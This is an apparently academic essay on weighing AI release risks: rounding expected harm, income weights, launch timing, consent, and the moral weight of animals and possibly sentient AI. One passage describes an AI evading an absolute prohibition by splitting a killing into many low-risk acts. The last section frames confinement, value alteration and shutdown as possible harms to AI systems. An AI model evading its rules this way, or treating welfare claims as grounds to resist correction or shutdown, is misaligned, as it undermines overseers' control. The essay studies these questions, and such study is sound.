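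That exposes a gap in the argument, but it leaves the doctor in an awkward position. She may give the risky antidote to any one patient but not to all of them, so she must refuse some patients who are no different from those she treats. She could follow a rule that limits the total risk, or draw lots. Either way, her reason for refusing a particular patient the cure for his headache would have to depend on the other patients.

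Dougherty also considers the view that a risk is acceptable whenever it is a good bet for everyone who runs it. He rejects this because of a case in which a roulette wheel distributes antidotes to a billion poisoned people. Someone can make either a billion vials of a basic antidote or one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures headaches. The second option is a good bet for everyone, but knowingly making one vial too few seems wrong. Dougherty admits he has no solution. We may be bad at imagining a billion headaches, or we may be wrong to think that lifts to the airport are permissible.

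### One release or ten thousand

The same question arises for AI companies, which repeatedly release new versions. Suppose every release has the same figures as the release-delay case, attacks are independent, and the population stays the same. The last row applies r(p) = p² once to the whole series.

| | 1 release | 1,000 releases | 10,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attack without delays | 0.02% | 18.1% | 86.5% |
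| Chance of at least one attack with delays | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Cost of the delays | $400 million | $400 billion | $4 trillion |
| Benefit in plain expected value | $300 million | $300 billion | $3 trillion |
| Benefit with risk aversion | $600 million | $528 billion | $3.74 trillion |

Plain expected value gives the same result for one release as for any number of them, because gains and losses grow in proportion. This is a considerable advantage because nobody has to decide which releases belong in the same series.

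The other methods lose this consistency. With a threshold of 1 in a million for each person, the benefit of a single delay counts as zero, but a thousand delays lower each resident's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, justifying each delay on its own but not all 10,000 together. Over a long series, the number of attacks gets closer to its average, so risk aversion makes less difference.

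People often judge risks as a series without noticing. The forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt as a way of reducing a person's overall risk, and denies that wearing one commits anyone to making sacrifices for isolated one-in-a-million chances. Legislators who impose a testing duty are also dealing with a series of risks, because the duty will apply to every release, and 1,000 releases without delays would carry an 18% chance of an attack. A company deciding about one release can more easily claim that its contribution is small. But if every company reasons this way, the country runs the 18% risk though nobody decided to accept it.

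### Rounding expected harm

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute prohibitions, such as one on killing people, that no amount of good could justify breaking. One purpose is to guard against faulty goals. If an AI concludes that killing millions of people would be for the best, it is much more likely to have faulty goals than to be right.

Absolute prohibitions are hard to apply to risky actions. A system forbidden to take any risk of killing could not drive to a supermarket, but one forbidden only to take actions that are certain to kill could take terrible gambles. Barrington proposes calculating the expected violation of the duty, such as the expected number of people killed, and rounding it to the nearest multiple of some fixed amount. The system chooses the option with the smallest rounded violation and breaks ties by ordinary expected value. The expected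 number of deaths from a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the system may go if the trip is worthwhile.

This improves on ignoring small probabilities because it accounts for how many people might die. A tiny chance of killing one person may round to zero, while the same chance of killing a billion does not. It also gives sensible results when every option is dangerous. If two options both carry a serious risk of killing someone, and the slightly riskier one would cure a billion headaches, the two risks will usually round to the same number, so the choice can be based on the headaches.

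The rounding does produce an odd pattern of choices. In one case, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will somehow let many others die. If the chamber is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, so he should not pull if he knows the chamber is loaded. If he knows it is empty, he has no reason to pull. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should pull in order to save the others. Barrington accepts this because, in his view, Ronnie's uncertainty removes the prohibition but leaves him a reason to act.

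The rule could apply to the developer in the release-delay case if releasing a dangerous model counted as violating a similar duty. How an analyst describes the risk would then matter less, because the expected number of deaths is 60 without the delay and 30 with it, whether the analyst lists one attack or 300 million residents. The verdict would instead depend on how these figures are rounded. If they are rounded to the nearest ten, they stay at 60 and 30, and the developer must wait however much users lose. If they are rounded to the nearest thousand, both become zero, and the developer should release because the losses from a month's delay outweigh its benefits.

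Barrington notices that a system could evade the prohibition by splitting one killing into many acts, each with a small risk. He suggests rounding more finely as the system uses up its allowance of risk. That works for a single system that keeps a record of its own acts, but less well for an industry. If ten companies each make eight releases without delay, they cause 4,800 expected deaths in total, but each company's share is 480, which rounds to zero to the nearest thousand.

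## Weighting stakes that fall unevenly

The totals so far count every dollar and every resident equally. But if a month's delay costs a cleaner and a banker $2 each, the cleaner probably misses the money more. Stakes can also fall unevenly in other ways, and each needs its own treatment:

- People differ in income, so the same sum matters more to some than to others.
- People differ in age and health, so they have different amounts of life to lose and can't all wait equally long for a cure.
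- Some people bear a risk while others get the benefit. If the developer in the release-delay case releases now, residents who don't use the assistant face the extra danger and gain nothing.
- Some people have no say in the decision.

An adjustment for income does nothing for a rich resident who never uses the assistant and whom nobody consulted.

### Why a poor person's dollar might count for more

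Bostrom distinguishes two reasons for giving $100 to a poor person instead of a rich one. The poor person will probably benefit more from it, which economists call the *diminishing marginal utility of income*. She may also have a stronger claim to it because she is worse off overall. This second reason would apply even if the rich person needed the money just as much, say because he had run out of cash and had to get a taxi home.

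*Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. One way to apply it is to add up the square roots of people's well-being instead of the well-being itself. Raising someone by 7 points from 9 to 16 then adds 1 to the total (from 3 to 4), while raising someone by 7 points from 64 to 71 adds only about 0.43. Derek Parfit, who gave the view its standard formulation in the 1990s, contrasted it with valuing equality for its own sake. An egalitarian may see something good in withdrawing a feature that only rich people can afford, even if nobody else benefits, whereas a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

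Economists usually adjust for income with a *distributional weight*, which multiplies each person's gains and losses in dollars:

weight = (reference income / own income)^η

The exponent η is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. A technical paper for Britain's Department for Transport derives the formula from the assumption that an extra pound is worth income^−η to the person who gets it. The weight is that value divided by the value of a pound at the reference income.

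| Own income | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reference income | 2 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 4 |
| The reference income | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the reference income | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Ten times the reference income | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

These weights reflect only how much people benefit from money. A prioritarian could choose a higher η to give the worse off extra priority, but the exponent would then combine an estimate of how people value money with a moral judgment. No study of spending or happiness could show that such an exponent was right.

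### British and American guidance

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising policies, uses this formula with an exponent of 1.3 and the national median income as the reference. Analysts first adjust household incomes for family size, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same money. Anyone who applies the weights must show the unweighted results beside the weighted ones. If a proposal has very large distributional effects, or aims to redistribute, the analyst should also estimate how it changes the welfare of the groups affected. An earlier edition, quoted in another paper for the Department for Transport, warned that weighting is "challenging" in practice.

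For costs and benefits in different years, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the corresponding exponent at 1.0 rather than 1.3, and lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5. It is odd for one ministry to use two values if the exponent simply describes how much people benefit from money, though one could argue that comparing a person with her richer future self differs from comparing two people.

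The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023) told federal agencies how to assess regulations. It left distributional analysis optional but pointed out that every total uses weights, since an ordinary sum gives everybody a weight of 1. For agencies that wanted to weight by income, it proposed an exponent of η = 1.4. It also warned that broad groups can hide the effects on the people in them. Suppose half of a group earn a quarter of the reference income and the other half earn three quarters. The group's average income is half the reference, which gives a weight of 2 at η = 1. But the individual weights are 4 and 1.33, which average 2.67.

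*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the weights remained in the circular after a public consultation. *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that the Biden administration finalised the circular in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. Agencies went back to the 2003 edition, which has no such weights. The economists who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government still disagree about it. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports updating the guidance, with some caveats.

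Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), calls the weights the most problematic part of Circular A-4. He argues that they express the Biden administration's values, not society's, and that studies of how one person values money don't show how to compare different people. He would prefer that every agency report costs and benefits for the same income groups and leave the weighing to the decision-maker. That is more transparent, but the decision-maker still has to judge how much a poor household's loss matters, and may not disclose that judgment.

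### Weighting the extra month

Suppose the 100 million residents who don't use the assistant earn half as much as the 200 million who do. Users are the majority, so they earn the median income and each has a weight of 1. At η = 1, each non-user has a weight of 2.

At $10 million per life, the extra month is worth $1 to each resident, or $200 million to users and $100 million to non-users. The measure costs $400 million. The weights double the non-users' share, which raises the total benefit to $400 million, equal to the cost. With the British exponent of 1.3, the benefit would be $446 million and would exceed the cost.

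But this calculation adjusts for the non-users' low income twice. A value per life reflects what people would pay for safety, and poorer people can afford less. If willingness to pay is proportional to income and users would pay $1 for the extra safety, non-users, who earn half as much, would pay 50 cents. An analyst who enters $1 for each non-user has already doubled that amount, and the weight doubles it again. To be consistent, she has to apply the weight to the 50 cents.

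| Method | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million per life for everyone, then weights | $400 million | $446 million | $464 million |
| $10 million for users and $5 million for non-users, then weights | $300 million | $323 million | $332 million |
| $10 million per life for everyone, no weights on lives | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |

Only the top row, which contains the error, ever reaches the $400 million cost.

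The double counting is easier to see in terms of deaths. At η = 1, one non-user's death counts as much as two users' deaths in the top row. People who want to help the poor usually want a poor person's death to count as much as anyone else's, not more, and a uniform value per life already ensures this.

Viscusi reports that the uniform figure is 1.9 times what an American worker at the 10th percentile of income would pay for their own safety, 1.4 times what one at the 25th percentile would pay, 1.3 times for the median Hispanic worker, and 1.2 times for the median Black worker. These ratios assume that the value people put on their own safety rises in proportion to their income. The same happens whenever an agency applies an average price to everyone. If users value a month's convenience at $2 on average, using that figure for every user overstates what poor users would pay to avoid the delay.

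If a 1% rise in income raises the value people put on their own safety by ε per cent, the weight and the lower value together multiply a person's safety benefit by

(reference income / own income)^(η − ε)

When ε equals η, the two effects cancel. The final version of the 2023 circular assumed that ε and η were equal, so it weighted money but not deaths. Viscusi objects that the evidence doesn't support this assumption, which appears to have been chosen to avoid devaluing the lives of people with above-average incomes. That seems a good moral reason for counting lives equally, but it isn't evidence about what people would pay.

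With users' lives valued at $10 million, the extra month passes only if the formula at least doubles the non-users' benefit, which requires η to exceed ε by at least 1. If ε is 1, as in the table, η would have to be at least 2.

A further correction helps the measure a little. Official values per life are averages, already lowered by the smaller sums that poor people would pay. If $10 million is the average for all 300 million residents, users value their own lives at $12 million and non-users at $6 million. The weighted benefit is then $360 million at η = 1 and about $398 million at η = 1.4. The measure still fails, but by too little to base a decision on.

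A prioritarian might defend the top row by arguing that saving poor people should count for more because they have had worse lives. But an income weight measures what a dollar is worth to someone, and there is no reason it should also measure how much priority her life deserves. Income also may not identify the worst off. A rich woman who dies in the attack at 30 has arguably had a worse life overall than a poor woman who lives to 85.

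Weighting can also favour release. If users earned half as much as non-users, the median income would still be the users' income, and non-users would have a weight of 0.5 at η = 1. Even with the same value per life for everyone, the benefit of waiting would fall to $250 million, while the cost would stay at $400 million. An assessor therefore needs to know who uses the assistant to tell whether concern for the poor is a reason to wait.

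### Who gains most from speed

Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence assume that everyone has 40 years left to live. Later in the same paper, he considers how people differ. Old and sick people are likely to die during a long wait, so they should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch kills everyone and more to gain if it succeeds. He therefore argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay.

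His basic formula shows how much people's interests can differ. If the risk of a fatal launch starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, someone with 60 years left maximises her life expectancy by waiting nine years, someone with 40 years left by waiting 7.3 years, and someone with ten years left by waiting 2.2 years.

Suppose half the population are 25 and expect to live another 60 years, while the other half are 75 and expect another ten. A delay of 4.5 years maximises total life expectancy. A planner who wants to give double weight to people who are worse off must first decide what "worse off" means.

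| Worse off means having | Who gets double weight | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| fewer years left | the 75-year-olds | 3.5 years |
| a shorter life in total | nobody, since both groups expect to reach 85 | 4.5 years |
| fewer years lived so far | the 25-year-olds | 5.8 years |

The factor of two is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the direction of the change. Giving priority to the worse off shortens the delay by a year if the worse off are those who will die soonest, and lengthens it by more than a year if they are those who have lived the fewest years.

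Bostrom rejects the last of these measures using a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has lived fewer years. Counting total lifespan explains why their claims are equal, and he thinks this measure would also favour speed in rich countries. If medicine keeps improving, young people there can expect longer total lives than most people who are old now, and people of around 80 have the shortest. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die young.

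Bostrom also considers what he calls the *full cup* view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is no great gain. This view favours waiting, because the young could lose years they would otherwise expect to have and the old have little to gain. He replies that people undervalue late life because it now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

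The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that a man of 80 has as strong a claim to ten more years as a woman of 20. Someone can agree that the years would be just as good for him and still think she should come first, because he has already had sixty years that she may never get. That view of fairness differs from the full cup, and Bostrom's reply doesn't refute it.

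Bostrom argues that the younger populations of poor countries don't reverse the conclusion, because people there still have fewer years left to live on average. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

### If the poor get less of the medicine or more of the danger

All this assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the new medicine. Bostrom acknowledges that the country that leads in AI may benefit more than others, but he leaves who gets access outside the scope of his paper. His formula can be adapted to include the chance of getting access. Take a poor woman with 30 years left, and suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year. If she were certain to get the medicine, she should want to wait 6.1 years. With a 10% chance of getting it,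 she should want to wait 6.9 years, and with a 1% chance, 11.2 years.

In the model, a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as a life of 40 years, so even a small chance of the longer life is worth a great deal. Unequal access therefore matters less than one might expect, unless it is extreme. Anyone who doubts that valuation has reason to give unequal access more weight than the model does.

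Unequal danger affects how long people should want to wait more than unequal access does. A launch that kills everyone harms rich and poor equally, but many smaller disasters would harm the poor more. Rich people would find it easier to get treatment in an engineered pandemic, for example, or to live through a long failure of the power grid. A risk that falls by 20% a year takes just over three years to halve, so someone who faces twice the risk should want to wait about three years longer. That is more than the difference in waiting time between someone with certain access and someone with a 10% chance of it. Bostrom's argument that speed is good for the poor depends mainly on their facing the same danger as the rich, which is an empirical question.

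People also care about one another. Bostrom notes that a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, although grandchildren who worry about her may prefer an earlier one. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. If the old get extra weight, so do the young people they care about, which pushes the date slightly later again.

### Bearing the risk without the benefit

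Income weights don't address the complaint that early release endangers non-users for other people's convenience. If everyone earns the same and a life is valued at $10 million, releasing a month early leaves each user $1 better off and each non-user $1 worse off. The early release passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the users could compensate the non-users.

Users could also actually compensate non-users. If each user paid 50 cents into a fund, the fund could give every non-user $1, and users would still be 50 cents better off. Everyone's prospects would then be at least as good as with another month of testing. Sending a dollar to each of 100 million people would probably cost too much to administer, but the developer could instead spend the $100 million on something that protects non-users, such as hospital security or vaccine research.

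Compensation looks less attractive if the non-users are poor, because the poorer people are, the less it costs to buy their agreement to a risk. If the non-users had half the users' income, they would accept 50 cents each, so the users would need to pay only 25 cents. A government that objects to this can require the developer to pay the same amount for everyone's risk, regardless of what each person would have accepted, on the same principle as using a uniform value per life.

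Non-users may also benefit, since their doctors or local shops may use the assistant and pass on some of the savings as shorter queues or lower prices. Economists call the question of who ends up with a gain or loss its *incidence*. The Office of Management and Budget gives the example of a manufacturer that passes part of a regulation's cost on to its customers, while its owners and workers bear the rest. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines the same problem for transport schemes, whose benefits can spread into other markets. For instance, a faster railway may let landlords charge higher rents, so that part of the benefit goes to them instead of the passengers.

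Official guidance can also leave out the people with the strongest complaint. British appraisals normally count only effects on UK residents. If a British AI company put people in Kenya at risk, an appraisal would ordinarily give their stakes no weight, however poor they were.

### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He cites his 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, which argues that nobody may gamble with everyone's life without their informed consent. On this view, consent is required even if the gamble is correctly calculated to be in people's interests. Imposing it on people because one knows better than they do what they want is paternalistic, which Häggström thinks is unacceptable when every human life is at stake.

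Bostrom's analogy between launching advanced AI and risky surgery supports letting a person refuse the risk, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the patient's chances. The analogy fails in another respect, because humanity can't decide person by person as patients do. If one person's refusal prevents the launch, everyone who would have accepted the risk also goes without the benefits.

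Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he says might be "a bit much" even for him. A unanimity rule would prohibit most of modern life, since drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk and aircraft fly over people who don't want them to. So he asks only for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

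A majority vote is not the same as consent, however. Nine patients on a ward can't consent to an operation on the tenth. A vote can provide democratic authority, which most people accept as a basis for taxes and speed limits. It is much less clear whether that authority also covers a risk of killing the people who voted no. Roughly two billion people are under 15 and couldn't vote, although on Bostrom's figures they have the most to lose from haste.

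The release-delay case shows how little a majority protects those who bear a risk for others. Two thirds of the residents are users, who each come out ahead if the developer releases now. If everyone voted in their own interest, release would win by two to one and the non-users would face the danger anyway. (Häggström's demand concerns superintelligence, and he need not apply it to a month's delay of an assistant.)

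Someone who shares Bostrom's view can also reply that waiting kills people who never consented to wait. If a launch needs majority support, perhaps a long ban does too. Häggström's position requires a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. Most people accept that difference, and medicine relies on it, since a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain. But the difference becomes harder to defend as the delay grows, especially if most people come to want the launch and a minority is preventing it.

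Informed consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. A surgeon can tell a patient the death rate from earlier operations, but nobody has such figures for superintelligence. Experts' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty, so voters could learn at most that the experts disagree.

Häggström guesses that hardly anybody would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no data, and the large international surveys cover milder questions. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In many of the countries,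 younger adults were more enthusiastic than older ones. One would expect the opposite if people judged AI by how soon they needed a cure for ageing.

That doesn't refute Bostrom, who says that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, for example because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or care about their grandchildren. It also doesn't confirm Häggström's guess, because someone can worry about chatbots at work and still accept a small risk of death for a cure. To test the guess, a survey would have to name a benefit and vary the risk, asking some people about a 1% chance of death and others about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. It would also have to check that the answers changed with the risk, since the amounts people offered to save birds changed little with the number of birds.

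## Counting animals and possibly sentient AI systems

All the stakes weighed so far belong to human beings. A *moral patient* is any being whose interests count morally for its own sake, and most philosophers think that many animals are moral patients. Some think AI systems might be too, or might soon become so. An analyst who wants to include such beings has to estimate three numbers and multiply them:

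weight = number of beings × probability that each is a moral patient × size of its stake relative to a human's

Suppose a measure affects 1,000 animals, each is 50% likely to be a moral patient, and each stands to lose a tenth of what a person would. Together they count as much as 50 people. The size of the stake depends on the decision as well as on the animal. A rule about AI systems that manage hen houses could change a hen's whole life, while delaying an AI assistant by a month would probably not affect her.

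### Welfare ranges for animals

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has estimated the *welfare ranges* of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an individual can be in at a given time. If a human's range is 1, an animal with a range of 0.5 has best and worst experiences that are half as intense. The range does not measure how long experiences last. If that animal lives for 10 years, its total capacity for welfare is a sixteenth of that of a human who lives for 80.

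Because nobody can measure the intensity of a bee's pain directly, the researchers started from theories about why pleasure and pain evolved, for example that they help animals learn or choose between options. They listed more than 100 traits that might indicate how strongly an animal can feel, such as the ability to give up a habit that no longer brings a reward, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. They combined the results in several models, ran simulations to get a spread of estimates, and adjusted these for how fast each species may experience time and how likely it is to be sentient.

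| Species | Middle estimate | Low estimate (5th percentile) | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

These figures come from research in 2021 and 2022. Rethink Priorities calls them placeholders, and a later book by Bob Fischer, who led the project, updates them. They are already adjusted for the probability that the animal is sentient, so multiplying them by that probability would discount the animal's interests twice. The project's technical note, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, treats the probability of sentience as the probability of being a moral patient. Someone who thinks a being could matter without feeling anything,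 for instance because it has goals, would need a different probability.

Suppose, for example, that a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as a hen can be, and that a cage-free barn would reduce this to a quarter. If her range were a tenth of a human's, a year of this improvement would be worth 2.5% of a year of healthy human life, so 40 hens would count for one such year. (This assumes that both species can feel as bad as they can feel good.) The number of hens needed is 12 with the table's middle estimate, about 5 with the high one, and 2,000 with the low one. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of human life, a year of this improvement for one hen is worth between $125 and $54,000. Even $125 is more than sixty times what a user in the release-delay case loses by waiting a month.

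Much of this uncertainty comes from disagreement about which model to believe. The low estimate for pigs is largely due to a model that counts neurons. Without that model, the 5th percentile would be 0.20 instead of 0.005. Rethink Priorities argues against using neuron counts as the only measure but included them among others. An expected total also requires the mean, which can be much higher than the middle estimate. For shrimp, the top 5% of the distribution alone contributes at least 0.057 to the mean, nearly twice the middle estimate.

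Critics have questioned almost every step. The researchers scored most traits as present or absent, although parental care in a chicken is very different from parental care in a human. Studies rarely report that an animal lacks a trait, which may inflate the estimates, though the project tried to compensate by counting missing data against the animals. Bees score higher than salmon, a result that Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible but had no principled way to change. The organization also assumes *hedonism*, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It thinks dropping this assumption might cut the animals' figures by about two thirds, a small change compared with the rest of the uncertainty.

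The most basic problem is that nobody can check whether a welfare range is correct. Two teams that chose different traits could get very different numbers, and no experiment would show which team was right. The method also works poorly for AI systems, because it relies on what pleasure and pain evolved to do, and language models didn't evolve. They learned from human writing, so they can also produce many outward signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything.

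### Equal interests and degrees of status

Rethink Priorities also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. If a pig's pain is as bad for the pig as a woman's pain is for her, the two pains have the same moral weight.

Shelly Kagan rejects this in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) summarises his view as holding that the weight of an interest depends on the moral status of whoever has it, and that status varies by degree with psychological attributes and potentials. An analyst who agrees has to multiply by a fourth factor, moral status. If a pig's status were a fifth of a human's, its pain would count a fifth as much as an equally bad human pain.

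Rethink Priorities considers such views very hard to defend. A common objection is that if sophisticated minds confer higher status, people with severe cognitive disabilities seem to have lower status than other people. Kagan responds by also giving some weight to what an individual could have been, but critics doubt that this matters enough to answer the objection.

If humans have higher moral status than pigs because they reason and plan better, an AI system that reasoned and planned better than humans might have higher status still. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a *super-patient*. One can avoid this conclusion by capping status at the human level, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find it suspiciously self-serving to put the threshold for full status just below ourselves and allow no higher status above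 it.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, takes seriously an even more radical kind of equality, in which every moral patient has an equal stake in life. The best possible life for an ant would then matter as much as the best possible life for an elephant. If a runaway trolley could hit either two ants or one person, this view would seem to require steering it at the person. Someone who holds only that equal *interests* count equally can deny this, because an ant probably has much less to lose.

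### Insects, microbes and AI systems

Even if each insect has very little at stake, insects may matter a great deal in total because there are so many of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put their number at about 10¹⁹. If each can experience a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a human, insects together count for as much as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the human population. If they have only a 10% chance of being sentient, their expected total is still more than a hundred times humanity's. For it to fall below humanity's, the probability that insects are sentient multiplied by each one's capacity for pleasure and pain relative to a human's would have to be less than one in a billion.

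*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) works out what this implies for utilitarians who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. The title is a pun on Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose we can replace a million people who each have a million units of pleasure with two million who each have one unit less. That seems an improvement. If we repeat the step often enough, we get an enormous population in which each person has only one unit, and many people find it repugnant to call that the best outcome. Sebo replaces the enormous human population with ants. If the ants would have more pleasure in total than a smaller number of humans, it would be better, other things being equal, to create the ants.

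He then considers microbes, which are far less likely to be sentient. Sebo calls this *Pascal's bugging* because, as in Pascal's Mugging, a large enough number can make up for any probability above zero, however small. He cites an estimate that Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, mostly in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes (microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each). Humans have less than 1% of the total. Sebo thinks the same reasoning could apply to AI systems, particularly if people one day build vast networks of artificial minds in space.

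He accepts these conclusions in theory but thinks utilitarians can avoid some of them in practice, because people don't know how to help insects reliably and because humanity's fate will affect how many sentient beings exist in the far future and how well they live. He regards the lack of knowledge as temporary. As people learn more about small animals, they may have to give those animals higher priority.

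Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think this advice is too gentle. If insects' interests outweigh ours, they argue, advising people to prioritise themselves a little less is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less. They don't say whether readers should accept the radical conclusion or reject its premises.

A better reason for restraint is that the multiplication gives the size of a stake but not whether it counts for or against an action. Sebo's example is climate change, which may increase the number of small animals. This could count heavily in favour of warming if their lives are good on balance, and heavily against it if their lives are bad. Nobody knows which is true. Adding 10¹³ human equivalents to a calculation without knowing whether they should be positive or negative makes the total less informative.

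### Minds that can be copied cheaply

Insects are numerous because they breed fast, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply faster still, since software can copy itself exactly wherever there is enough hardware. Digital minds could also need fewer resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, although the extra speed would need more hardware.

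Digital minds might also experience more well-being in each moment. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose its whole future in seconds, as in a fire, but cannot gain nearly as much from any single meal. Engineers would not have to keep that imbalance, and they could also create minds whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being.

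Before multiplying by the number of AI systems, an analyst has to decide what counts as one. It could be a *model*, the set of trained numbers that a company stores and copies; an *instance*, a running copy of that model; or a single conversation. One instance may handle many conversations at once, and a conversation may move from one machine to another. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running in a second place.

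How we count individuals matters much more for death than for suffering. If an instance is in distress for an hour, the distress is the same whether we describe it as one long episode or as sixty one-minute conversations. But if each conversation is an individual, one assistant may account for millions of deaths a day. If the individual is the model, closing a conversation is more like forgetting an afternoon, and nobody dies until the company deletes the last copy.

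Identical copies are hard to count. If a thousand machines run the same computation on the same input, one could count a thousand experiences or one experience happening in a thousand places. On the second view, exact copies add nothing to the total, but a developer could still inflate it by giving each copy a slightly different input.

A developer that wanted to release an AI system early could therefore change the verdict by starting a billion copies that each wanted an early release, and then pointing out that most of those affected were in favour. Political rights raise the same problem. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, welcomes the prospect that digital minds with equal rights would be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions, provided they are wise and well tested. Someone who has less confidence in their designers has more reason to worry.

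An assessor can block the cruder tricks by counting only individuals who would exist whichever option the developer chose, or who existed before anyone proposed the measure. Nobody is wronged by never having been copied. But this rule can't apply to bad lives. If the testing would create a million miserable instances, they would have a complaint once they existed, and the developer shouldn't be able to dismiss it on the grounds that it had created them.

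### A million model instances in the release-delay case

At $10 million per life, the extra month costs $100 million more than its safety benefit is worth. Suppose it also lets the developer fix a fault that would otherwise burden 1 million instances of the new version, each with a 1% chance of being a moral patient. That makes 10,000 patients in expectation. The extra month then breaks even if sparing each actual patient the burden is worth $10,000. With 1 billion instances, it breaks even at $10 per patient.

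| Individuals spared the burden | Expected moral patients | Value to each actual patient that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 0.01 | $10 billion |
| 1 million instances | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 billion instances | 10 million | $10 |

At $250,000 for a year of human life, $10,000 is worth about two weeks and $10 about 21 minutes. If each of the billion individuals is a ten-minute conversation, $10 is a larger stake than it seems, because the conversation would have to be bad enough to cancel out 21 good minutes of a person's life. An analyst who divides AI systems into more individuals should therefore also reduce the stake assigned to each. Otherwise she could get any total she liked by choosing a smaller unit.

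The 1% is also uncertain. *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, reports estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI would exist by 2025 and 50% by 2050. These estimates are for any AI system, so the probability for a particular assistant should be lower. If it were 4.5%, the burden on each patient would need to be worth only about $2,200.

The same stake counts against the extra month if the testing causes the burden, so an assessor can't assume that concern for AI systems favours caution. Safety testers may put a model through thousands of hostile conversations, lie to it about its situation, or threaten to shut it down to see how it reacts. If this imposes a burden of $10,000 on each actual patient among the million instances, the extra month falls short by $200 million instead of $100 million. Even at the official value of $14.2 million per life, where the extra month passes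 by $26 million, a burden of more than $2,600 per patient would make it fail.

### Safety measures that might harm the systems

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examine this conflict in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) by asking how we would judge the standard safety methods if the system were a moral patient. As *AI Welfare* summarises their list, developers confine systems, keep them ignorant of their situation, inspect their internal workings, alter their values, train them with rewards and penalties, and shut them down. Doing any of these to a person would need a strong justification. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension is real and moderately strong, and recommend looking first for measures that serve both safety and welfare, such as understanding what happens inside the models.

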